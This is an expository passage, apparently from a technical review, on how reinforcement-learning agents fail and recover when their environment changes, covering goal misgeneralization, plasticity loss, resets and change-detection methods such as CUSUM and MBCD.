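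Some figures show the size of the loss. Suppose that the training data make three categories plausible for a new picture, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that always repeats its first choice is right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses a point at every step until someone stops the game. An agent that works by elimination tries the most likely category, then the next, and makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, but it can guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best probabilities for it:

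$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(a \mid x, D)}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *a* is the guess and *D* is the training data. For the three categories, this gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and an average of 1.7 wrong guesses. In the experiment, agents that switched to random guesses after a mistake, or that worked by elimination, did better on new pictures than the ordinary deep Q-network, although all three had performed equally well in training.

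Training data $D$ rarely identify a single environment. They leave a range of environments $M$ that fit what the agent has seen, each with some probability $P(M \mid D)$. Testing the agent on a new level is like placing it in an environment drawn from that range without telling it which one. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$, so a game can be partly hidden even from an agent that sees the whole screen. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge.

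The best policy for such a problem generally uses memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about $M$. It may also include actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo, either by looking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map always earns more reward there. If it can read only 80 per cent of new maps, looking through windows is the better policy for new zoos, but standard training will have taught it to use the map.

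The right amount of randomness in an agent's actions depends on how uncertain each situation is, so adding randomness to all of them does not reliably prevent failure. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalized them for disagreeing. At test time, the combined agent could still choose any action that at least one policy favoured. With 200 training levels per game, this method clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy. The new method avoided that decline.

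These results concern new levels of the same game. The theory guarantees good performance only if the range of environments the agent considers includes the true one in the right proportion. A rule change that the designers didn't anticipate may fall outside that range, and then even an agent that reasons perfectly about its uncertainty has no hypothesis that fits.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

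An agent that fails a test may get stuck, walk into enemies or act at random, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability. It may instead keep all its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The coin gives 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the dangers and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin on the way. It picked up the coin a little more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

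Further tests showed that the agent's policy had learned to move right rather than seek the coin, while its value function, which PPO trains alongside the policy, had learned to predict reward at the end wall. The value function gave its highest estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the policy carried the agent straight through it in all 114 trials.

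An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the real one in training. In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

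"Goal" here describes how an agent behaves, not what it wants. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by heading for a destination or by following a fixed rule without one. If heading for a destination is the better explanation but the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths from simple rules and say the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

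The reward function in CoinRun was correct throughout, and the agent scores badly under the same rule it trained on. In Kangaroo, by contrast, an agent that punches monkeys is doing what the scoring rewards.

The distinction matters for recovery because the network learns by correcting errors in its predictions. If the game still gives rewards and the network keeps training, each arrival at a wall without a coin brings less reward than the value function predicted, and the estimate falls. In many uses, however, nobody computes a reward after training ends, so even a network that could still learn has no reward error to correct. An operator may notice an agent that gets stuck, but is less likely to notice one that runs smoothly to the wrong place.

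The agent would need another source of information in place of the reward. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information from those levels. ACE went for the coin, so experience of the changed levels can help even without a reward. This result comes from one game, in which the coin and the end of the level are easy to tell apart.

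Brown and Young extended this research to agents whose goal changes during training. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another, for three million steps each. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were largely predictable, as a simple model that gave each object one score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit it.

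After retraining on a new goal, agents were still drawn to the shape or colour of their old goal, even when the new one had neither. If both goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, retraining strengthened the attraction to red, and the agent learned less about the new shape than it otherwise would have. The recovery measures described earlier can miss this, because an agent can regain its full score after a change of reward and still carry the old preference, which will reappear when both objects are present. Each training maze for these 108 agents contained only one object, so the old preference did not lower their scores during retraining.

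### How far varied training closes the gap

The standard remedy for these failures is to vary the training, as described earlier, because a rule that depends on an accidental detail stops earning reward when that detail keeps changing. A common way to do this is domain randomization, which randomly sets features such as textures, friction or level layout for each round of training.

To measure how much variety Procgen agents need, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels before the gap closed. Larger networks also did better on new levels. Simpler games need less variety, and *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000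 levels are enough in MiniGrid.

Methods designed to generalize have not always helped much. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared them with ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and the ordinary algorithms did better. Ghosh and colleagues later achieved gains with such a method, so this result does not always hold.

However, the number of training levels is a poor predictor of which changes an agent can handle. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as the most demanding Procgen games needed. Those levels varied in everything except the coin's position relative to the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment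 with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and agents trained this way could find a coin anywhere.

Reliance on position was harder to unlearn in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner to find it until that region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the remaining mazes, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce either an agent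 that seeks the cheese or one that runs to the corner. If every maze later has its cheese elsewhere, the agent that runs to the corner may get no reward.

Their experiments with domain randomization supported this. In two of three maze games, agents pursued the wrong goal until it differed from the right one in about 10 per cent of training levels. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough.

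An alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's actual return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy and V is the expected return. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is not. A training program that keeps selecting high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that minimizes its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralize in this way within the set of levels under consideration.

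Choosing levels by regret worked better than choosing them at random in most cases. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when 1 per cent of levels were informative, while domain randomization had needed 10 per cent. The strongest version succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside small mazes. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than domain randomization in the game with keys and chests.

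All these methods require that someone can generate informative situations and that the reward is correct in them. If no training level separates the coin from the wall, and the level-editing program cannot create one that does, selecting levels by regret cannot find one. Generated levels may also differ from the ones that matter. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes matching generated levels to human-designed ones as an open difficulty.

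Varied training levels alone also cannot prepare an agent for real drift, in which the same observation starts to require a different action. If coins begin to subtract points and the wall begins to add them, an agent trained on any number of levels still sees the same screen as before.

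## Why does further training repair an agent so slowly?

When coins start to subtract points, an agent can recover only by learning from new experience. The obvious way is to continue training, which researchers call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is slow because each update corrects only part of an old estimate, and the corrections have to spread from one state to the next. A network that has already trained for a long time may also have lost some of its ability to learn.

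### Unlearning a single reward

Suppose an agent reaches a junction where turning left earns 10 points and turning right earns 5. After it has learned both values accurately, the reward on the left drops to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so its estimate for turning left falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31 and finally 4.78. The agent turns left seven times without reward before its estimate for turning right is higher.

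Decisions further from the reward take longer to correct. Suppose now that the turn-off to the 5-point option comes several moves before the end of the route, and there is no discounting. Q-learning moves the value of each action towards the value of the next one, so an action's value cannot fall until the next action's value has fallen. If the agent updates each action's value once per trip, in the order it takes the actions, the delays are as follows.

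| Moves from the turning to the old reward | Trip on which its value first falls | Trips before the 5-point option looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 97 |

A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the seven visits to two. But if rewards vary by chance, large corrections make the estimates jump after every lucky or unlucky result. In a neural network, they also disturb the values of other observations. A replay buffer allows many updates per trip, but at first most of its samples still contain the old reward.

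The agent wastes these trips because a model-free agent stores its goal and its skill in the same numbers. In the Door Key game, the value of stepping towards the key depends on both the key opening the door and the green square giving a reward, but the network outputs only the combined value. If the reward moves to a red square, the agent cannot keep the part of a Q-value that concerns keys and doors while replacing the part that concerns the reward. It has to correct the values of all the states from which it used to head for the green square. A policy network has the same problem because it stores which action to take without a separate record of the goal. Fine-tuning can still reuse some of the network's internal features, such as those that locate the key.

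### The cost of one small change

A better algorithm than Q-learning would not remove this cost in every case. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied an algorithm that has already solved a decision problem with S states, A actions and H steps. Someone then makes a series of tiny changes, each of which shifts some probability from one possible next state to another for a single action in a single state. They proved that in the worst case, keeping even an approximate value up to date takes an average computing time per change of about

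$$(SAH)^{1-o(1)}$$

where the exponent approaches 1 as the problem grows. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is on the order of a billion operations for each change. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

In the proof's hard cases, many early states lead to the same small group of later states. A few changes to those later states can alter which early state is best, and finding the new best one requires searching a large collection of sets for the one that overlaps most with a given set. If the conjecture holds, no method is much faster than checking nearly all the sets.

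Adding a new action takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average computation per added action depends on the number of steps and the desired accuracy but hardly at all on the number of states. A new action can never lower the best achievable value, so each estimate only rises, and it can rise by a meaningful amount only a limited number of times. Changes to existing actions can push the same estimates up and down indefinitely. By this measure, an agent needs less computation to take account of a new tool than to correct for an old one that has stopped working.

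The theorem covers only computing time and assumes the algorithm receives each change directly. After an unannounced change, the agent also has to gather evidence of what changed. But real tasks may have a structure that makes updates much faster than the worst case. Papadimitriou and Peng see the result as a warning and suggest that restarting may sometimes be better than updating.

### What long training does to a network

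Agents often lose some of their ability to learn during training, although the calculations above assume that they don't. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function from a replay buffer. SAC normally updates its networks once per step. In one version, they collected 100 steps of experience and updated the networks 100,000 times on those steps alone before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

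Nikishin and colleagues trained an SAC agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. But a new agent with fresh networks learned quickly when it started with the failing agent's stored experience. The failing agent had therefore collected enough data to do well, but its networks could not learn from it. They call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. The task never changed in these experiments, but an agent whose reward changes after millions of steps may have a similar problem, because old experience has shaped its network before any new experience arrives.

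According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved from this explanation towards faults they can measure inside the network. One is inactive units. Most of these networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every input, no error signal reaches its incoming weights, and training stops changing them.

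Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each unit a score by dividing its average output by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of unit *i* and N is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. The share of dormant units in DQN agents rose steadily during training on Atari games. Removing these units did not affect the agents' game scores, so the units had stopped contributing.

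The main cause appears to be the network's changing targets. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell, but when they shuffled the labels during training, the number jumped at each shuffle. The targets in Q-learning also change, because each one includes the network's latest estimate of the next state's value. When agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, the number of dormant units still rose, and it fell only when the researchers also kept the targets constant.

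One experiment tested how well a previously trained network could learn something new. A DQN network was trained until it had many dormant units, then both it and a randomly initialized network were trained to copy a successful agent. The randomly initialized network kept improving, while the previously trained one got worse. The two networks differed in many ways, so this test does not show that dormant units alone caused the difference.

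### Plasticity loss over many changes

*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training cannot improve it as effectively as it would improve a freshly initialized one. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities.

The most extensive evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They first used image classification, which lets researchers keep the difficulty constant. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, thousands of times. It reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as, or worse than, a simple linear model, and no learning rate they tried prevented the decline.

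They then used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The friction could vary by a factor of 100, from 0.02 to 2.00, so the ant had to adapt its gait each time. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one.

Even with constant friction, standard PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues note that experiments of this kind usually stop at about three million steps, which is too early to show the collapse. They attribute it to both forgetting and plasticity loss, because the agent lost a good policy and could not learn it again.

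One contributor was Adam, the standard rule for turning error signals into weight changes. Adam divides a running average of the error signal by a running average of its size, and with the usual settings the second average responds much more slowly. A sudden large error can therefore cause a very large change in the weights. Making both averages respond at the same rate helped a lot, but the ant still got worse as its environment kept changing.

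Dohare and colleagues found that the declining networks had more inactive units, larger weights and more units that duplicated one another. These signs do not explain every case of plasticity loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased plasticity loss without making any of the three signs worse.

More recent research has not settled on a cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that an agent's learning changes its own targets, so each update effectively gives the network a new problem, and it derives two mechanisms of plasticity loss from this. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that how random a PPO agent's actions are significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

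Training can also fail for reasons other than plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated bodies with noisy sensors or motors. Plasticity fell most early in training. On the four-legged robot with the noisiest sensors, however, training failed mainly because the agent's value estimates grew out of control, and it did not recover.

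Plasticity loss does not explain every slow recovery either. Dohare and colleagues say it builds up over many tasks and may not appear over just a few. Balloch's PPO agent recovered slowly from the change of keys even though its earlier training had been short. Slow unlearning and the need to discover the new key probably mattered more in that case than plasticity loss.

### Resetting the network

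The simplest remedy is to give part or all of the network new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an Atari agent designed to learn from little data, they reset only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps, because the earlier layers contained useful information about the images.

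Resets raised SPR's combined score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated control tasks, they raised SAC's score from 501 to 656, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The gains were largest for agents that made many updates per step. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

Each reset causes a sudden drop in performance. On easy tasks the agent recovers within a few thousand steps, but a real robot could fall over in that time. Keeping several networks and resetting them one at a time can soften the drop, as in Reset Deep Ensembles, a method that *AltNet* describes. Resets also depend on stored experience, and Nikishin and colleagues found that discarding it at each reset greatly reduced performance. After an unannounced change of reward, much of that experience is out of date, so a reset could lead the agent to relearn the old task.

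In later tests by Bordne and Biedenkapp, agents with resets had better combined scores than plain SAC at every level of sensor and motor noise, and their lead grew with sensor noise. Resets helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one. The study used five runs per setting. It did not change the task during training, so it measured learning under noise rather than recovery from a change.

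### Replacing only the units that do little

A full reset discards useful knowledge along with the faults. ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues propose, periodically reinitializes only the dormant units. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the reinitialized units do not immediately affect the network's output. On 17 Atari games, ReDo did better than either periodic resets or a penalty on large weights. Reinitializing random units or the most active ones made performance collapse.

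Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces units more gradually. After each ordinary update, it adjusts a running estimate of how much every unit contributes:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here *h* is the unit's output and the weights $w_k$ carry that output to the next layer. The algorithm finds the units with the lowest *u* and replaces them the way ReDo does. A new unit starts with a usefulness of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is very slow. In one image experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

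With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the ant recovered after each change in friction with little or no loss of plasticity. A penalty about ten times larger also kept the ant learning without continual backpropagation, but it limited the agent to a mediocre policy. In a preliminary comparison on the ant, ReDo with a small penalty did much better than standard PPO but worse than PPO with the larger penalty alone. ReDo's advantage on Atari therefore may not carry over to other algorithms and tasks.

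In reinforcement learning, the performance of continual backpropagation was sensitive to the replacement rate, which someone has to choose. The method also measures a unit's usefulness only on current data, so it may discard a unit that the agent would need if old conditions returned.

### Normalization and shrinking steps

Layer normalization rescales the signals within each layer so that they keep the same average and spread. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that adding it to a version of DQN improved performance across 57 Atari games, though the experiment could not show that better plasticity caused the improvement.

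Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, explain one benefit and one hidden cost. Normalization links the units in a layer, so a small error signal can reach even an inactive unit and may revive it. But it also means that doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged. Weights tend to grow during training, and a step of a given size changes the direction of a large set of weights less than that of a small one. If η is the chosen learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, the effective learning rate for ordinary gradient steps is

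$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

If the weights triple in size, learning slows to a ninth of its original rate, or to a third with optimizers that fix the size of each step. An agent may therefore have almost stopped learning by the time the environment changes, even though its learning rate setting has stayed the same.

Normalize-and-Project counters the slowdown in learning by adding normalization throughout the network and regularly scaling each layer's weights back to their original size. Agents trained with this method played a sequence of Atari games and, after 400 million frames, outperformed a freshly initialized agent using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. However, the slowdown is often useful when the task stays the same, because the agent can learn some parts of the value function only with very small steps. Someone who removes it may have to plan a replacement,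 which is difficult without knowing when the next change will come.

Normalization does not combine well with every other remedy. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets alone did better than resets with layer normalization at all three levels of sensor noise. With motor noise, the combination did better. Dohare and colleagues found that a different form of normalization helped at first but later led to lower accuracy than ordinary training.

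### When a fresh start is better

Earlier training can give an agent a head start, but it can also leave its network less able to learn. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on all the kinds so far. The network that kept training was more accurate up to about 40 kinds, but then it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

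The crossover at 40 applies to one network and one set of images, and no comparable figure exists for reinforcement learning in general. But it suggests that fine-tuning is better after a few related changes, and that starting fresh becomes more attractive after many. Preserving plasticity can make the advantage of earlier training last longer. On the 5,000th pair of objects in the earlier experiment, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125.

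The choice between further training and starting over also depends on the source of new data. An agent with a large buffer of relevant experience, or a simulator that takes little compute, can retrain a new network without much risk. PPO keeps little past experience, so a full restart returns its performance to the starting level. For a machine already in use, a slow repair may be less disruptive than a restart.

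Developers can test how far an agent can adapt before they release it. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) describes a tool that changes settings of a simulated environment, such as physical parameters, and continues training the agent under each change. The tool searches for pairs of similar settings where the agent adapts to one but not the other. These pairs mark the limit of what further training can repair. The tool also checks whether an adapted agent still performs well in the original environment, since successful fine-tuning may damage old skills.

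### Patching the policy without retraining it

All these remedies still change the network by training it. *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) presents NAPPING, a method that leaves the trained network unchanged and overrides its choices only where they have stopped working. In the paper's example, a driver whose brakes have become weaker needs to brake earlier behind a slow car but can otherwise drive as before.

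NAPPING compares situations using the network's internal descriptions of them, which should be close together when the situations call for similar actions. After each action, a scoring function rates the immediate result. If the score is below a threshold, NAPPING marks the situation as a failure and tries other actions there. It applies the same correction to nearby situations where the old policy would have chosen the same action. If the correction later fails in one of these situations, NAPPING adds that situation as a new point and divides the region by assigning each situation to the closest point.

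This avoids Q-learning's slow updates. At the junction described earlier, NAPPING could reject the left turn after one bad result, whereas Q-learning needed seven. But one unlucky result can also make NAPPING reject a good action.

Xue and colleagues tested NAPPING with 40 episodes before a change and 40 after it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they set properties such as gravity and pole length to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. The agents were not told about the change and looked for it by tracking their average score over five episodes. With NAPPING, a PPO agent's median score returned to the maximum of 200 in under ten episodes. Fine-tuned agents showed no sign of adapting within 40 episodes, but the test was too short to show how well they would eventually have done.

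The results were weaker in harder games. In a road-crossing game, agents with NAPPING succeeded about half the time after a change, while the other agents learned nothing useful. In Angry Birds, where players launch birds at pigs, the pass rate fell from just over 90 per cent to below 40 and then recovered to about 80. The agents had some help in this game, because the test signalled when a change had occurred. They failed to regain their earlier performance when they had to destroy a new object, a bone.

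NAPPING works only with a limited set of separate actions, and a person must choose its scoring function and threshold for each game. The scoring function can give the agent information that ordinary training lacks. In Angry Birds, it counts the pigs each shot destroys, so the agent quickly learns whether a shot worked. In the Door Key game, the agent could not learn from a score based on immediate reward that it had picked up the wrong key.

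## How can an agent notice a change that nobody announces?

Many of the repairs described above work best when the agent has a signal that the task has changed. It can then raise its learning rate, clear old experience from its replay buffer or start exploring again. Each of these steps hurts performance if nothing has changed, so without an announcement the agent has to detect the change first.

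### Reward, value errors and prediction errors

Falling reward is the simplest signal, and it reveals any change that makes the agent do worse. But it can be slow, because many tasks give a reward only at the end. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) warn that where mistakes are serious, reward may drop too late for the agent to avoid harm.

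Two other signals, the value error (the bracketed term in Q-learning) and the prediction error of a world model, can appear within an episode. Suppose the yellow key stops opening the door in the Door Key game. The world model predicted an open door, so its error is large on the first attempt. The value error is tiny, only 1 per cent of the state's value with a discount factor of 0.99, because the agent is still at the door with the key, a state to which its network gives a high value. If the green square stops giving a reward instead, the value error is large when the agent arrives, but the prediction error of a model that predicts only the next image does not rise.

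An agent can get a clue to what changed by comparing its errors in predicting rewards and observations. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) trained one network to predict rewards and another to predict observations. The reward network's error jumped when they reversed the rewards, and the observation network's error jumped when they altered the images.

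### Adding up small surprises

A single large error may be chance, and a small but lasting one may never stand out. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with both by adding up errors over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its usual average. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

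If k = 0.5 and h = 8, a change that produces a surprise of 2.5 standard deviations at every step adds 2 to the sum each time, so the sum reaches 8 at step 4 and passes it at step 5, raising the alarm. A steady surprise of 0.9 adds 0.4 per step and raises the alarm at step 21. A steady surprise below 0.5 adds nothing.

A lower threshold shortens these delays but causes more false alarms. The last column below uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

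| Threshold h | Alarm for a surprise of 2.5 | Alarm for a surprise of 0.9 | Average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Step 3 | Step 11 | 340 |
| 8 | Step 5 | Step 21 | 19,000 |
| 12 | Step 7 | Step 31 | 1 million |

Adding up errors works much better than waiting for one large error. A rule that raises the alarm at any single error above 3 standard deviations would take 56 steps on average to catch the smaller change and would give a false alarm about every 740 steps. But in a real game, one odd situation can produce a run of large errors, so false alarms may be more common than in the table.

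### A library of models

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduced MBCD, a method that applies CUSUM to a growing library of world models. Each model covers one set of conditions and predicts the next state and reward, along with its uncertainty. After every step, MBCD divides the likelihood of the result under each stored model by its likelihood under the current one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the stored model's running sum. Another sum tracks the evidence that no stored model fits. The agent switches to a stored model and its policy when that model's sum passes the threshold, and starts a new model and policy when the other sum does.

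If the models were exact, a threshold of *h* would keep the false alarm rate at or below $e^{-h}$ per step, and the worst expected delay would be roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the predictions under the new conditions differ from those under the old. Doubling *h* only doubles the delay, but it squares the bound on the average time between false alarms. Alegre and colleagues could therefore set *h* to 100, which allows less than one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps, and still detect changes within a few steps. The models are learned estimates, so the real rate could be higher.

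MBCD was tested on a simulated running robot that met headwinds, joint faults and new target speeds. When the robot first met a new condition, MBCD's score fell temporarily, and so did the score of a similar agent with only one model and one policy. MBCD did better when old conditions returned, because it could go back to a stored policy and perform almost optimally. In a test where conditions changed every 25 steps after initial training, it nearly matched an ideal agent that had the best policy for every condition and knew of each change immediately.

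MBCD did not create a separate model for the wind, which hardly altered how the robot moved. The missed change did little harm because one policy worked in both conditions.

### When the agent's own learning sets off the alarm

CUSUM assumes that errors have a stable average until the environment changes, but a learning agent's errors change even when the environment doesn't. A new policy may earn less reward or take the agent into rooms that the world model predicts badly. Errors also shrink as the agent learns, so a threshold that suits early training may later be too high to catch a real change. Alegre and colleagues start testing only after a warm-up period, when the networks in a new model mostly agree with one another. They note that if conditions can change arbitrarily fast, every method will fail on some sequence of changes.

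*Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) compares rewards from two points in training to tell whether a change came from the agent's policy or the environment. The method chooses a reference policy close to the agent's policies at both points, then weights the rewards by how likely the reference policy would have been to take the same actions. Both sets of weighted rewards then estimate the same policy's score, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the environment changed. CUSUM adds up the results of these comparisons.

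In 50 runs per setting on two simple control tasks, the method gave no false alarms and missed no changes. The average delay ranged from 3.7 to 4.8 policy updates. But each update used 100 episodes, and an episode in the pendulum task lasted 200 steps, so a delay of four updates meant about 80,000 steps. The comparison also fails if the two policies differ too much, so the researchers sharply reduced the learning rate while they waited for a change.

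Zollicoffer and colleagues instead let the threshold move with the model. At each step, the DreamerV2 agent combines its history and the current image into an internal description of the situation. They also compute descriptions from the history alone, from the image alone and from neither, and use KL divergence to measure how far each one is from the full description. In familiar conditions,

$$D_{\text{history only}} + D_{\text{image only}} \le D_{\text{neither}}$$

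The test raises an alarm when this inequality fails. Every term in it comes from the trained model, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Early in training the test flags almost everything as new, but this stops as the model learns.

The test's false alarm rate in unchanged environments was at most 1 per cent. RIQN, an older detector that uses CUSUM and needs a hand-tuned threshold, had rates of 17 to 43 per cent on four Atari games. When the floors changed in Kangaroo, the new test detected it after 10 steps on average, compared with 166 for RIQN. RIQN was often faster on simulated robots but gave more false alarms. Both detectors could barely detect some changes. When the damping changed on a four-legged robot, the new test's scores distinguished changed from unchanged conditions hardly better than chance. The test also does not use reward, so it could miss a change of goal that leaves the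 screen looking the same.

Even with a moving threshold, the agent's own habits can still cause some false alarms. In one MiniGrid test, an agent had always crossed a room from left to right and never seen the back of a door. When it started on the other side, the detector flagged the unfamiliar view instead of the actual change, a goal that no longer worked. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent.

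### What to do after an alarm

MORPHIN, which de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) present in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, connects an alarm to a response. It applies the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, to the total reward of each episode. An alarm resets exploration to its maximum but leaves the learned Q-values in place. MORPHIN also adjusts the learning rate to the size of each value error δ:

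$$\alpha^* = \alpha + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(|\delta| - 5)}}$$

Small errors leave the rate close to its normal value α, an error of 5 raises it halfway to the maximum, and larger errors bring it close to the maximum. This reduces the conflict described earlier between unlearning an old reward quickly and staying steady when rewards vary by chance.

De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN on a nine-by-nine grid where the goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. MORPHIN relearned the task in an average of 136, 175 and 168 episodes after the first three changes. Ordinary Q-learning needed 256 episodes after the first change and did not relearn the task in time after the next two. Over the whole experiment, MORPHIN took 23,292 steps and ordinary Q-learning 40,684. But the ordinary agent never restarted its exploration, so the result does not show how much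 the detector adds over exploring all the time. MORPHIN also stores its values in a table, and its developers have not yet extended it to deep networks.

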